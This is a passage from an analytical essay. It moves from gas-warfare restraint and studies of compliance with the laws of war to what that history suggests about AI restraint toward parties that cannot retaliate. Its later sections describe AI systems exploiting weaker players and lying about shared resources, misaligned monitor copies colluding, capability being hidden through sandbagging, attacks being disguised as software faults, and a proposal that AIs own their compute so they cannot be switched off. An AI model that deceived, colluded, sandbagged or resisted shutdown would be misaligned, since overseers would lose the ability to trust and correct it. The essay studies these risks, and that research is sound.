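The weather is one possible explanation for the Soviet restraint, which did not come from fear of Finnish gas. Mustard gas freezes at about 14°C, and much of the fighting took place far below zero, which made gas less useful. The League had also expelled the Soviet Union in December, and Britain and France were considering sending troops to help Finland. A gas attack might have persuaded them to do so. The norm may have contributed too, since Finland was a European state and a party to the Protocol, but the Soviet air force was bombing Finnish towns at the time.

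American restraint towards Japan in the summer of 1945 is also hard to explain by fear of reprisal, because by then Japan could have done little to retaliate.

The quarries at Adzhimushkay, near Kerch in Crimea, are a disputed case. Thousands of Soviet soldiers and civilians took refuge in the tunnels when German forces captured the area in May 1942, and some held out until October. Survivors and Soviet investigators reported that the Germans pumped poison gas into the tunnels, but others think the Germans used smoke and explosives. It is hard to tell which afterwards, because ordinary smoke can also suffocate people in a closed tunnel.

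If the Germans did use a war gas there, it was only weeks after Churchill had publicly promised to retaliate for any gas attack on the Soviet Union. That would be a limited failure of deterrence, like the grenades that Japanese soldiers threw on Guadalcanal. Local commanders may have thought that an underground attack would remain unknown or seem too small to start a gas war. The evidence is too uncertain for the case to strongly support either side.

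### What the statistics add

James Morrow has done the most relevant statistical work. His article *When Do States Follow the Laws of War?* (2007) argues that treaties restrain enemies mainly by making clear what each can expect from the other. If one side breaks a rule that both have accepted, the other is likely to break it too. The 2009 draft explains the data and results in more detail.

Morrow's data cover wars between states from the Boxer Rebellion of 1900 to the Gulf War of 1991. Each case is one state's conduct towards one enemy on one subject, such as prisoners, bombing, or chemical and biological weapons. He and his assistants graded how serious and how frequent the violations were, then combined the grades into four levels of compliance. Of the 947 cases graded on evidence about the state's conduct, 41 per cent showed full compliance and 6 per cent the lowest level.

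Morrow then used ordered probit, a form of regression for outcomes that can be ranked but not measured exactly, to estimate how a state's conduct varied with its enemy's. Each side's conduct influences the other's, so a simple comparison would exaggerate the effect. He corrected for this with an instrumental variable, which isolates the part of the enemy's conduct that is not a response to the state's own.

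Enemies tended to comply to a similar degree, differing by no more than one level in over 90 per cent of cases. States responded to violations 28 to 162 per cent more strongly when both sides had ratified the relevant treaty than when one or neither had. When both had ratified, facing an enemy that ignored the rules, rather than one that kept them all, lowered a state's own compliance by about one level. Ratification by itself improved the conduct of democracies but not of other governments.

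States complied best with the rules on chemical and biological weapons and worst with those on the treatment of civilians. Morrow attributes this to how easily individual soldiers can break each rule. Any armed soldier can kill a civilian, but he can use gas only if his commanders issue it. Governments can therefore control the use of gas more easily, and are less likely to mistake one soldier's violation for enemy policy and retaliate.

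These results support the idea that reciprocity restrains armies, but they are weak evidence about gas. Morrow acknowledges that when both sides keep a rule, his data cannot show whether each feared reprisal or simply restrained itself. He also assumed that any state could have acquired chemical or biological weapons, so he counts a country as complying even if it used none because it had none. Some of the compliance he records may therefore reflect a lack of weapons.

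There are also very few separate wars to study. The data set contains 222 cases on chemical and biological weapons, each covering one side's conduct toward one enemy, and 29 of them involve major violations. Only 23 of these involve known use of chemical weapons. They come from four wars, and 18 are from the First World War. Some of the other cases do not belong in the category. One is Ethiopia's use of expanding bullets against Italy, and counting it makes the gas war in Ethiopia look less one-sided than it was.

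Later researchers used this data to compare norms with deterrence and found that norms better explained the non-use of gas. However, the data covers too few wars to support a firm conclusion, and the comparison did not account for how useful gas would have been in each war. A government that refrained because gas would gain it nothing may therefore appear to have followed a norm.

Morrow's figures do show that gas is not unusual in being used by only one side. Of 102 pairs of enemies, 23 included at least one side that broke the rules on chemical or biological weapons, and in 14 of those 23 (61 per cent) only one side did. The equivalent share is 55 per cent for aerial bombing and 58 per cent for conduct at sea. In several of the most lopsided bombing campaigns, including those against Ethiopia, North Korea and North Vietnam, the victim had too few aircraft to reply. Bombing never acquired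 a taboo like the one on gas, so states seem to exploit an enemy's inability to reply whether or not a strong norm exists.

Morrow also checked whether states answer one kind of violation with another, for example by mistreating prisoners in response to bombing. Of 28 possible links between different subjects, five were statistically significant by a lenient standard, compared with about three expected by chance. Two of the five were in the opposite direction from the one expected. This supports the reprisal view's emphasis on retaliation in kind, because victims without gas apparently do not systematically compensate by breaking other rules.

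General military weakness mattered much less. Stronger states committed somewhat more violations, but the effect was small and almost disappeared when both sides had ratified the treaty. Ethiopia did not benefit from this pattern, although both it and Italy had joined the Geneva Protocol. This is perhaps because joint ratification works through the expectation of a reply, and Ethiopia could not reply in kind. Morrow's 2014 book *Order within Anarchy* keeps the main findings on ratification and reciprocity.

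In *Covenants Without the Sword*, Valentino, Huth and Croco (2006) studied all wars between states from 1900 to 2003 and found no evidence that signatories of the Hague or Geneva conventions intentionally killed fewer civilians than non-signatories. This held for democracies and for wars in which both sides were party to the treaty. They found instead that states killed civilians when they expected this to force an early surrender or damage the enemy's war production.

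The two studies conflict less than they appear to. Morrow examined many rules, including those that protect soldiers who can retaliate, while Valentino and colleagues counted the deaths of civilians, who usually cannot. If treaties work mainly by reciprocity, they should protect civilians least. But the study of civilian deaths does not directly test the gas taboo, because other weapons and starvation caused most of the deaths.

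It also found that neither the attacker's type of government nor ethnic or religious differences between the two sides explained how many civilians died. This is some reason, though not a strong one, to doubt that racism or dictatorship was the main cause of the gas attacks on Ethiopia and China. Ethnic difference is a crude measure of contempt, and a leader may despise an enemy of his own religion.

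Susan Martin studied American decisions to use irritant gas and herbicides in Vietnam, where the enemy could not easily reply in kind. She found that norms mattered, but military usefulness mattered more. A survey experiment in Chilton's *The Laws of War and Public Opinion* found qualified support for the idea that democracies keep the laws of war when they expect the enemy to do the same. Survey answers are only a rough guide to what respondents would accept from their government in a real war.

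### What would separate the explanations

The attacks on Ethiopia and China show that the norm was too weak to protect people without gas or masks from an attacker who had much to gain. They do not show that Germany and Britain would have gassed each other's trained armies if neither had feared retaliation. Japan's differing conduct towards its enemies, especially its orders at Leyte, is better evidence that restraint rested on fear of reprisal.

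At Khalkhin Gol, the Soviet army had gas but, in Japan's view, poor protection against it. Japan therefore had a military reason to use gas, yet it held back. This suggests that it feared retaliation in kind, but the evidence is weaker because Japan also wanted to avoid a larger war.

The opposite combination, an opponent with good masks but no gas and no ally to retaliate for it, would be just as informative. An attack on such an opponent would count against the view that masks were enough to prevent gas attacks between the major powers. None of the wars in the table provides a clean example. Iran came closest in the middle years of its war with Iraq, when its protection was improving and it had not yet used gas. Comparing a month-by-month record of Iraqi attacks with the dates when Iranian units received masks and when Iraq first believed that Iran had gas could show which change mattered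 more.

Staff papers would help most, because they can show what officers expected before anyone knew the outcome. If an Italian study from the North African campaign concluded that gas would work but that Britain would retaliate, it would support the reprisal view. If it concluded that gas would fail against British masks, it would support the view that Italy held back because gas had little military use. Advice against using gas would be evidence for the norm if it came from an officer who expected gas to succeed and saw no danger of a reply.

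## What the record implies for AI restraint toward parties that cannot retaliate

Researchers can roughly test whether an AI system's restraint depends on the threat of retaliation by giving it the same choice twice, once against a party that can hit back and once against a party that cannot. Historians cannot repeat Mussolini's decision with an Ethiopia that had its own gas. The test results matter because increasingly capable AI systems may deal with people, or with weaker AI systems, that cannot retaliate. Writers on AI disagree about what would then keep the stronger system from coercing or harming them.

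*AI Rights for Human Safety* (Salib and Goldstein, 2026) proposes giving AI systems legal rights so that both they and humans would have something to lose from a fight. The abstract of an earlier version compares this to how trade between countries tends to keep the peace (Goldstein and Salib, 2024). Mohseni (2026), in *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry*, replies that trade will stop protecting people once AI no longer needs them. He draws on the biology of species that depend on each other and on bargaining theory, including work on why a declining power may act before its rival grows stronger. Neither argument rests on the history of gas warfare, so applying any lesson from Ethiopia or China to AI means reasoning by analogy.

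### Giving both sides something to lose

Salib and Goldstein model humans and AI systems as players in a prisoner's dilemma. Each side does better by attacking, whatever the other does, though both would be better off if neither did. They think today's law leaves humans and AIs in this position, and that each side would try to permanently disempower or destroy the other. A permanent victory would also remove the danger of retaliation.

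One proposed remedy is to let AI systems make contracts, own property and sue those who harm them, as companies already can. The two sides could then make many small deals, and an attacker would lose all the later ones. Schelling's account of gas involves the same repeated game, but the penalty there is retaliation in kind rather than lost trade. In a standard version, each side earns 3 a round if both cooperate and 1 if both betray, while a side that betrays a cooperating partner earns 5. If betrayal ends cooperation for good, the betrayer gains 2 now and loses 2 in every later round, so cooperating is at least as good for a side that values the next round at least half as much as the present one.

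Salib and Goldstein argue that a bare right not to be needlessly harmed, like the protection some animals have, would change little. The Geneva Protocol is a partial parallel because it forbade Italy to use gas but gave Ethiopia nothing to withhold in response. A trading partner can stop trading even if it has no weapons.

*How Should the Law Treat Future AI Systems* (2025) suggests that a stable legal status could give advanced AI a reason to cooperate. It adds that rights need not prevent people from temporarily switching a system off, because this may do it no lasting harm. *AI Rights with an Off-Switch* (2026) also tries to reconcile rights with safety, through due process and by balancing one party's rights against another's.

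*Against Coercion* (2026) goes further and would give an AI inalienable ownership of its weights, the numbers that store what it has learned, and of the computing resources it needs to exist. It predicts that AI systems will value such a contract partly because it would protect them from one another. That could help a weaker AI, but only if stronger ones would make some sacrifice to defend it, which few governments did for Ethiopia or China. Inalienable computing resources would also stop humans from switching an AI off, which is one of the few penalties they can impose on it.

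Trade protects people only while the AI wants something from them. As Mohseni notes, Salib and Goldstein set aside the most capable systems, which might need nothing from humans and risk nothing by attacking them. *The Possibility of Artificial Intelligence Becoming a Subject and the Alignment Problem* (2026) also favours cooperation, but concedes that humans could no longer enforce an agreement once AI surpassed their abilities. It points out that AI systems are now the ones with no recourse if humans break an agreement.

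### When the stronger side needs nothing

Mohseni's model divides a fixed stock of resources between humans and an AI that does not care about them. Let x be the share that humans need to be as well off as they were before the AI existed. Let θ (theta) be the fraction of its full output that the AI can produce without human help. Let γ (gamma) be the loss that humans could inflict on the AI if cooperation broke down, also as a fraction of its full output. The AI will accept an agreement that leaves humans better off than before only if

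x < 1 − θ + γ

Suppose humans need a fifth of the resources. An AI that can do only half its work alone would lose the other half without them, so it is better off leaving them a fifth. If it can do 95 per cent of its work alone, and humans could do enough harm to reduce that by another 5 percentage points, it would lose only 10 per cent without an agreement. That is less than the fifth humans need, so no such agreement is possible. Mohseni assumes, but does not prove, that more capable systems will depend less on people and that people will be able to do them proportionately less harm.

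Even a peaceful agreement can leave the weaker side worse off than if the two had never met. Bargaining guarantees each side only what it would get if the talks failed, and a stronger side can make that outcome very bad for the weaker one. The Hoare–Laval plan of 1935 would have been such an agreement, giving Italy much of Ethiopia in return for peace.

Once humans have no such leverage, only the AI's own concern for them can keep them as well off as before. Mohseni calls this concern alignment and measures it as the weight, between 0 and 1, that the AI gives to human welfare relative to its own goal. If the AI needs nothing from humans and they again need a fifth of the resources, his formula requires a weight of at least 0.24 when the AI gets one unit of what it wants from each unit of resources, 0.76 when it gets ten, and 0.97 when it gets a hundred. The exact numbers depend on the units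 chosen for the two goals, and the rise towards 1 depends on assuming that the AI's use for resources grows without limit relative to what humans need.

Matthew Barnett, whom Mohseni cites, argued in 2024 that an AI that did not need humans would also have less reason to harm them. The history of gas partly supports this, since most opponents without gas have not been attacked with it. Mohseni agrees about an AI that can get what it wants without taking anything from people. But he thinks an AI with open-ended goals would compete for land, energy and materials, and could harm people by outbidding them. On this view, the danger depends on how much the stronger side wants what the weaker side has. Italy, for example, attacked Ethiopia because it wanted the country, and gas made the conquest easier.

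If bargaining fails, restraint has to come from the AI system's values. Mohseni reports that the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton thinks an AI will replace humans unless it cares for them as a mother cares for her baby. In his essay series *Otherness and control in the age of AGI* (artificial general intelligence, usually meaning AI that matches people at most mental tasks), Joe Carlsmith discusses how agents with different values should treat one another and the ethics of seeking and sharing power. One essay covers "deep atheism", a basic mistrust of nature and of intelligence by itself, and Carlsmith is sympathetic to much of it. On this view, greater intelligence will not by itself lead a system to spare a weaker party, so its makers would have to give it values that do.

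Carlsmith also considers the economist Robin Hanson's complaint that people who worry about AI treat it as alien and seek too much control over the values that will steer the future. He finds parts of the complaint unconvincing but thinks it points to a real discomfort. The complaint is also relevant to how humans treat AI systems while humans are stronger.

If the analogy with gas holds, AI developers would have to consider whom an AI's values protect. Governments in the 1930s applied the norm against gas more readily to one another than to Africans, and an AI that treats its users well might similarly give little weight to strangers or other AI systems. Its values would also have to hold when it was about to fail at something important. Italy first used gas in Ethiopia after its offensive had stalled, and Japan used it heavily at Yichang to avoid defeat.

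### Enforcement and protection

Others would rely on third parties to restrain a powerful AI. Hanson argues that a law all parties accept matters more than shared values, and that people could live on income from what they own. Mohseni replies that someone has to enforce such a law after humans have lost their leverage. The enforcer would be either another AI, whose concern for humans would then matter, or a constraint inside the system, which is a form of alignment. The League of Nations had a similar problem, because the members that could have hurt Italy most had other priorities.

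Some proposals would govern AI by controlling the chips and data centres it needs. Mohseni points out that this gives leverage only to whoever controls them, and that everyone else depends on how that group behaves, much as China depended on the United States to cut off Japan's oil.

Mohseni also works out how strong enforcement would have to be when many versions of an AI compete. Suppose aligned versions leave humans a fifth of their resources, misaligned versions keep everything, and versions with more resources spread faster. The misaligned versions will take over unless penalties take at least a fifth of their resources on average. If monitors confiscate 80 per cent of the resources of each version they catch, catching half of the misaligned versions is enough, because the average loss is 40 per cent, but catching one in five is not, because the average loss is only 16 per cent.

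The result is worse if the monitors are AI systems from the same population, because misaligned monitors do not report misaligned versions. In the first example, enforcement then works only while fewer than half the systems are misaligned. Beyond that point, the misaligned versions take over. Mohseni therefore recommends choosing monitors from outside the population they watch.

The gas record also suggests making an attack less useful, as masks and protective suits did. In Mohseni's model, when humans have less to lose from a breakdown in cooperation, they get an agreement that is at least as good, and often better. Computer systems that are hard to break into, or reserves of food and power that an AI does not control, might therefore protect even people who could not retaliate. These defences would work only while they kept up with the AI, much as gas masks gave incomplete protection once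 armies had mustard gas.

### Experiments with powerless partners

Economists use two games to test whether people treat others well only because the others can respond. In the dictator game, one player divides a sum of money and the other has no way to respond to an unfair split, as *Do people expect different behavior from large language models* (2026) explains. In the ultimatum game, the second player can reject the offer, which leaves both with nothing. Across collections of human experiments, people give away about 28 per cent on average in the dictator game and offer about 40 per cent in the ultimatum game. The 12-point difference is a rough measure of how much more people offer when the other player can refuse.

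Nobody seems to have published this comparison for recent language models, the text-generating systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. In *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation*, Affonso (2026) had 25 models play 38 games, including the dictator and ultimatum games, but he does not report the dictator results. His full data are public, so other researchers could make the comparison.

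Separate studies allow a cruder comparison. *Benevolent Dictators* (Einwiller, Ghosh Dastidar and colleagues, 2025) tested eight models, mostly small or older ones, in the dictator game. It used ten wordings of the request, repeated each ten times, and varied the background instructions, amounts and currencies. *Understanding the Mechanism of Altruism in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studied one small model, Llama-3.1-8B, in more detail.

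| Source | Who decided | Game | Share offered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human experiments | People | Dictator | About 28% |
| Human experiments | People | Ultimatum | About 40% |
| Einwiller and colleagues | Eight models from different companies | Dictator | Usually 50% |
| Zhang and colleagues | Llama-3.1-8B | Dictator | 46.4% |
| Affonso | Models made by Anthropic | Ultimatum | 40–50% |

These figures don't show models offering less to a partner who cannot refuse. But they come from different models given different instructions, so the differences between them mean little. A language model also gives up nothing by being generous, since it has no use for the money. Einwiller and colleagues suggest that the models may lack self-interest or fall back on an equal split as a safe answer.

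The generosity was also easy to change. One of the eight models, Google's Gemini, gave away far more when the currency was called "BTC" than when it was called "Bitcoin". Llama gave 22.1 per cent when Zhang and colleagues told it to act as a selfish person, and 49.1 per cent when they changed only the word "selfish" to "generous".

The models could probably recognise that they were being tested. Affonso began the instructions by announcing a game, and Einwiller and colleagues asked the models to assume they had money to share. Both games are also famous, so descriptions of them are probably in the models' training text. Neither study measured whether the models recognised a test, and a system that recognises one might behave better than it otherwise would.

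Zhang and colleagues also changed the model's internal activity directly. They found the pattern that separated generous from selfish choices in the dictator game, then strengthened or weakened it while the model played other games. Strengthening it also raised the model's offers in the ultimatum game, and weakening it lowered them. The same internal process therefore seems to affect giving whether or not the recipient can refuse. This is modest evidence, from a single small model, that the model's offers are not based only on the chance of rejection.

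### The last round

Affonso's best evidence on retaliation comes from the prisoner's dilemma and similar games that lasted ten rounds, a number the models knew in advance. A player who betrays its partner in round nine can expect punishment in round ten, but nobody can punish a betrayal in round ten. The table gives the share of games in which each model cooperated in rounds nine and ten.

| Model | Round 9 | Round 10 |
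|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 55.6% | 56.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 64.8% | 56.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 60.9% | 32.2% |
| GPT-4.1 | 47.1% | 1.5% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 54.1% | 0.0% |
| GPT-5 Nano | 1.3% | 0.5% |

Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-4.1 behaved as the reprisal view predicts, cooperating about half the time until punishment became impossible and then almost never. The two Opus models changed much less. Affonso interprets this as cooperation for its own sake, but concedes that these models may not have reasoned through what the last round meant. In his summary, he credits Anthropic's leading models in general with cooperating to the end, but Sonnet 4.5's cooperation rate fell by nearly half. By comparison, people cooperate in the last round 10 to 20 per cent of the time.

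The last round is an imperfect stand-in for a defenceless party because both players choose at the same time, so a model that betrays its partner may be protecting itself from betrayal as well as taking advantage. The larger models in the table (all except GPT-5 Nano) played only against fixed strategies, once per combination of game and strategy. Some of those strategies always betrayed, which lowers the average for a model that answers betrayal with betrayal, as Opus 4.6 nearly always did.

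In *Bosses, Kings, and the Commons*, Borah (2026) gave one player more power than the others. Four copies of the same model shared a pool worth $120 for up to twelve rounds. After each round, whatever they left in the pool doubled, up to the original $120, but if less than $12 remained, the pool was permanently lost. Each player earned a third of what it took plus a quarter of what everyone left.

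In the equal version, all four players chose at once and could take at most $30 each. In the other versions, one player chose last, after seeing what the others had taken. This player was either a "boss", who still had the $30 limit, or a "king", who could take everything left. In the final version, the king could also lie to the others about the size of the pool. The table gives the share of five runs in which the pool lasted all twelve rounds.

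| Model | Equal players | Boss | King | King who can lie |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 100% | 100% | 100% | 60% |
| GPT-5 | 100% | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| o3 | 100% | 40% | 40% | 20% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 100% | 40% | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 100% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| o4-mini | 40% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Much of this exploitation was also bad play. If the three weaker players take $30 between them, a king who takes the remaining $90 earns $30 and destroys the pool. Leaving it earns the king $22.50, and the pool refills so the king can earn that again in the next round. A purely selfish king would therefore wait until the last round to take everything. In the successful runs that Borah describes, GPT-4o and o3 took little as kings until the final round, then took a large share, so their earlier restraint is weak evidence that they cared about the others. The weaker players also had a little power,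 because they could respond to a greedy king by taking more in the next round.

*When Agents Lie* (2026) reports a case of models taking advantage of a different AI. Five players split a restaurant bill equally, so each could gain by ordering the expensive dish, and they announced their choices beforehand. A single Llama model averaged 0.82 a round among four GPT models, which averaged 2.37, and 0.02 among four Claude models, which averaged 2.62. A Claude model among GPT models earned the same as they did. Llama could have ordered the expensive dish too, but it seemed to trust the announcements as promises. According to the study, the result depends on the structure of the game.

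### Where the comparison with states fails

An AI's dispositions come from training, which can change them much faster than an army changes its habits. In Affonso's games, cooperation among OpenAI's small models fell from 50.3 per cent in GPT-4o Mini to 1.5 per cent in GPT-5 Nano, while cooperation among Google's Flash models rose from 8.3 to 56.8 per cent. Results from one version are therefore poor evidence about the next. A developer could deliberately strengthen an AI's restraint, which no one could do to the Italian air force in 1935. But a company could also weaken that restraint by accident in the next version, and anyone who controlled the system could remove it on purpose.

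Decisions about gas and germs passed through many people, and some of them objected. Advisers opposed Churchill's gas plan, and General Umezu rejected the plague attack on California. Copies of one AI model probably share most of its dispositions, so if a government or company handed such decisions to them, a harmful disposition might meet no objection at any level. Copies could also monitor one another poorly. But testing one copy reveals something about all of them, whereas Badoglio's caution about germs revealed little about other Italian generals. Sharing a disposition does not make copies treat one another kindly, as Borah's kings showed.

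Concealment could be easier or harder for an AI than for a state. An AI might disguise an attack as an accident or a software fault, much as Japan's germ attacks could pass for natural outbreaks. It might also hide how capable it is. In Mohseni's model, every highly capable system, aligned or not, hides its ability if humans would halt any system they knew to be highly capable and hiding is easy enough. Researchers can already get language models to do badly on capability tests on purpose.

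Developers can study an AI system more closely than historians can study the Japanese general staff, because they can repeat a test thousands of times, record everything the system writes and examine its internal activity. Zhang and colleagues traced generosity in Llama to a set of 2,048 internal features, 0.024 per cent of the total they could measure. When they switched the features most active in step-by-step reasoning to their selfish setting, the model gave 10.3 percentage points less, compared with 0.6 points for a random set of the same size. The method has so far worked on a small model dividing imaginary money, and a more capable system with something to gain might be much harder to interpret.
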